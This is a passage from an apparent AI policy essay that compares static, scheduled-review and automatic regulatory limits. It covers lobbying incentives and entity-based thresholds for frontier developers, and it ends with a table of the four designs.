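Each review gives companies another chance to argue for a looser limit. Schuett and colleagues warn that regulators who work closely with developers need to watch for industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Companies lobby over static rules too, but mainly over the original bill and later amendments.

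How much a company will spend on lobbying depends on how long a win would last. Suppose a looser limit saves it $10 million a year. If it discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the saving is worth about $17 million today if it lasts two years, $61 million if it lasts ten and $100 million if it is permanent. Winning a rule that will stand for ten years is therefore worth much more than winning a single two-year review. Winning all five reviews in a decade is worth the same $61 million, so reviews don't have to increase total spending on lobbying. But they do make it harder for others to keep up, because a large company can send lawyers to all five, while a charity or a start-up may only manage one.

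A formula leaves less to argue about at each update, but companies will try to influence the choice of detector, the list of edits and the definitions. Few outsiders follow these details, even though changing a definition can loosen a limit as much as changing the number, as happened with US showerheads.

A one-way rule stops the regulator from loosening the limit, so it also makes mistakes permanent, as when the limit in the earlier example became stricter than the detector could verify. It can also lead the regulator to keep a looser limit. Suppose a regulator thinks that a stricter limit has a 70 per cent chance of bringing benefits of $10 million a year and a 30 per cent chance of causing losses of $30 million a year, and that two years' experience will show which. On average, the stricter limit loses $2 million a year. If the regulator can't loosen it again, it should leave the old limit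 in place. If the regulator can reverse a mistake, a two-year trial costs $4 million on average and then brings an expected $7 million a year, because the stricter limit stays only if it works.

Companies will also fight a rule harder if it can only tighten. A permanent tightening that costs $10 million a year is nearly six times as expensive as one that the next review could reverse.

Legislators could make loosening difficult instead of impossible. They might let the regulator loosen the limit only after the independent body had published evidence that the detector could no longer support it. The old limit would return after two years unless new tests confirmed the problem.

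### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of individual models. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US companies develop frontier systems.

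A spending threshold would probably need far fewer changes than a compute threshold, because frontier companies change more slowly than their models. Spending is also easier than compute for legislators without technical training to understand, and a high threshold exempts small companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that regular updates can't fix a compute threshold if training compute stops being a good guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is also becoming harder to count. For example, regulators have to decide whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed training run. If two states decide differently, the same model could be covered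 in one and exempt in the other, even if both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

A law aimed at companies can also address dangers that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of a secret algorithm that a foreign government wants to steal. It applies even before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. If a law covered only models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

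A spending threshold still goes out of date. A company that spends $200 million and doubles its spending every year will pass $1 billion after about 2.3 years. Training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year increases fivefold in about 13 months. In this example, the spending threshold lasts about twice as long, which is an improvement but doesn't justify leaving it unchanged for a decade. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that cheaply distilled a dangerous model, and companies would argue about which expenses count as covered research.

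A company-size threshold determines which companies a rule covers, so it can't replace a limit on untraceable outputs. It would also be a poor way to decide who must meet that limit, because a fraudster can use a small company's image generator as easily as a large one's. Ball and Ramakrishnan restrict their proposal to the risks of frontier AI and don't present it as the only form of regulation. A static spending threshold for frontier developers could therefore coexist with an adjustable traceability limit for image generators from companies of every size.

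### Four designs compared

| | Static | Reviewed every two years | Two-way automatic | One-way automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty for companies | High until the legislature acts | Moderate, because each result is open | Known formula, unknown future measurements | Known formula, and no loosening |
| Speed of change | Often years | Two years, plus any delay | Months after a new test | Months, but only to tighten |
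| Public cost | Lowest | Evidence and consultation for every review | Regular tests, occasional full reviews | Regular tests, occasional full reviews |
| Main risk of error | The number goes out of date | The review is late or reaches the wrong answer | A bad measurement moves the limit until the next test | A bad measurement tightens the limit permanently |
| Main target for lobbying | The original bill and amendments | Every review | The detector, edits and definitions | The original formula, then the detector, edits and definitions |

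A static rule suits a number that there is little reason to change, such as a 90-day deadline for publishing an audit. It also suits a number that people use too rarely to justify the work of updating it. A country whose regulator has too few experts to stand up to companies might use static rules more widely, but it would have to accept that some will become too loose.

Scheduled reviews work better than a formula when people still disagree about the goal or the metric, as they do with compute thresholds. Adopting a formula would mean choosing one side, and the other side would keep trying to repeal it.

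Two-way automatic adjustment requires an agreed goal and a measurement that outsiders can repeat. It is most useful when the measurement can improve or worsen between reviews, as a detector's miss rate can. One-way tightening makes sense only if a level that is achievable today will stay achievable and legislators fear a future government weakening the limit more than they fear a mistake that nobody can correct.
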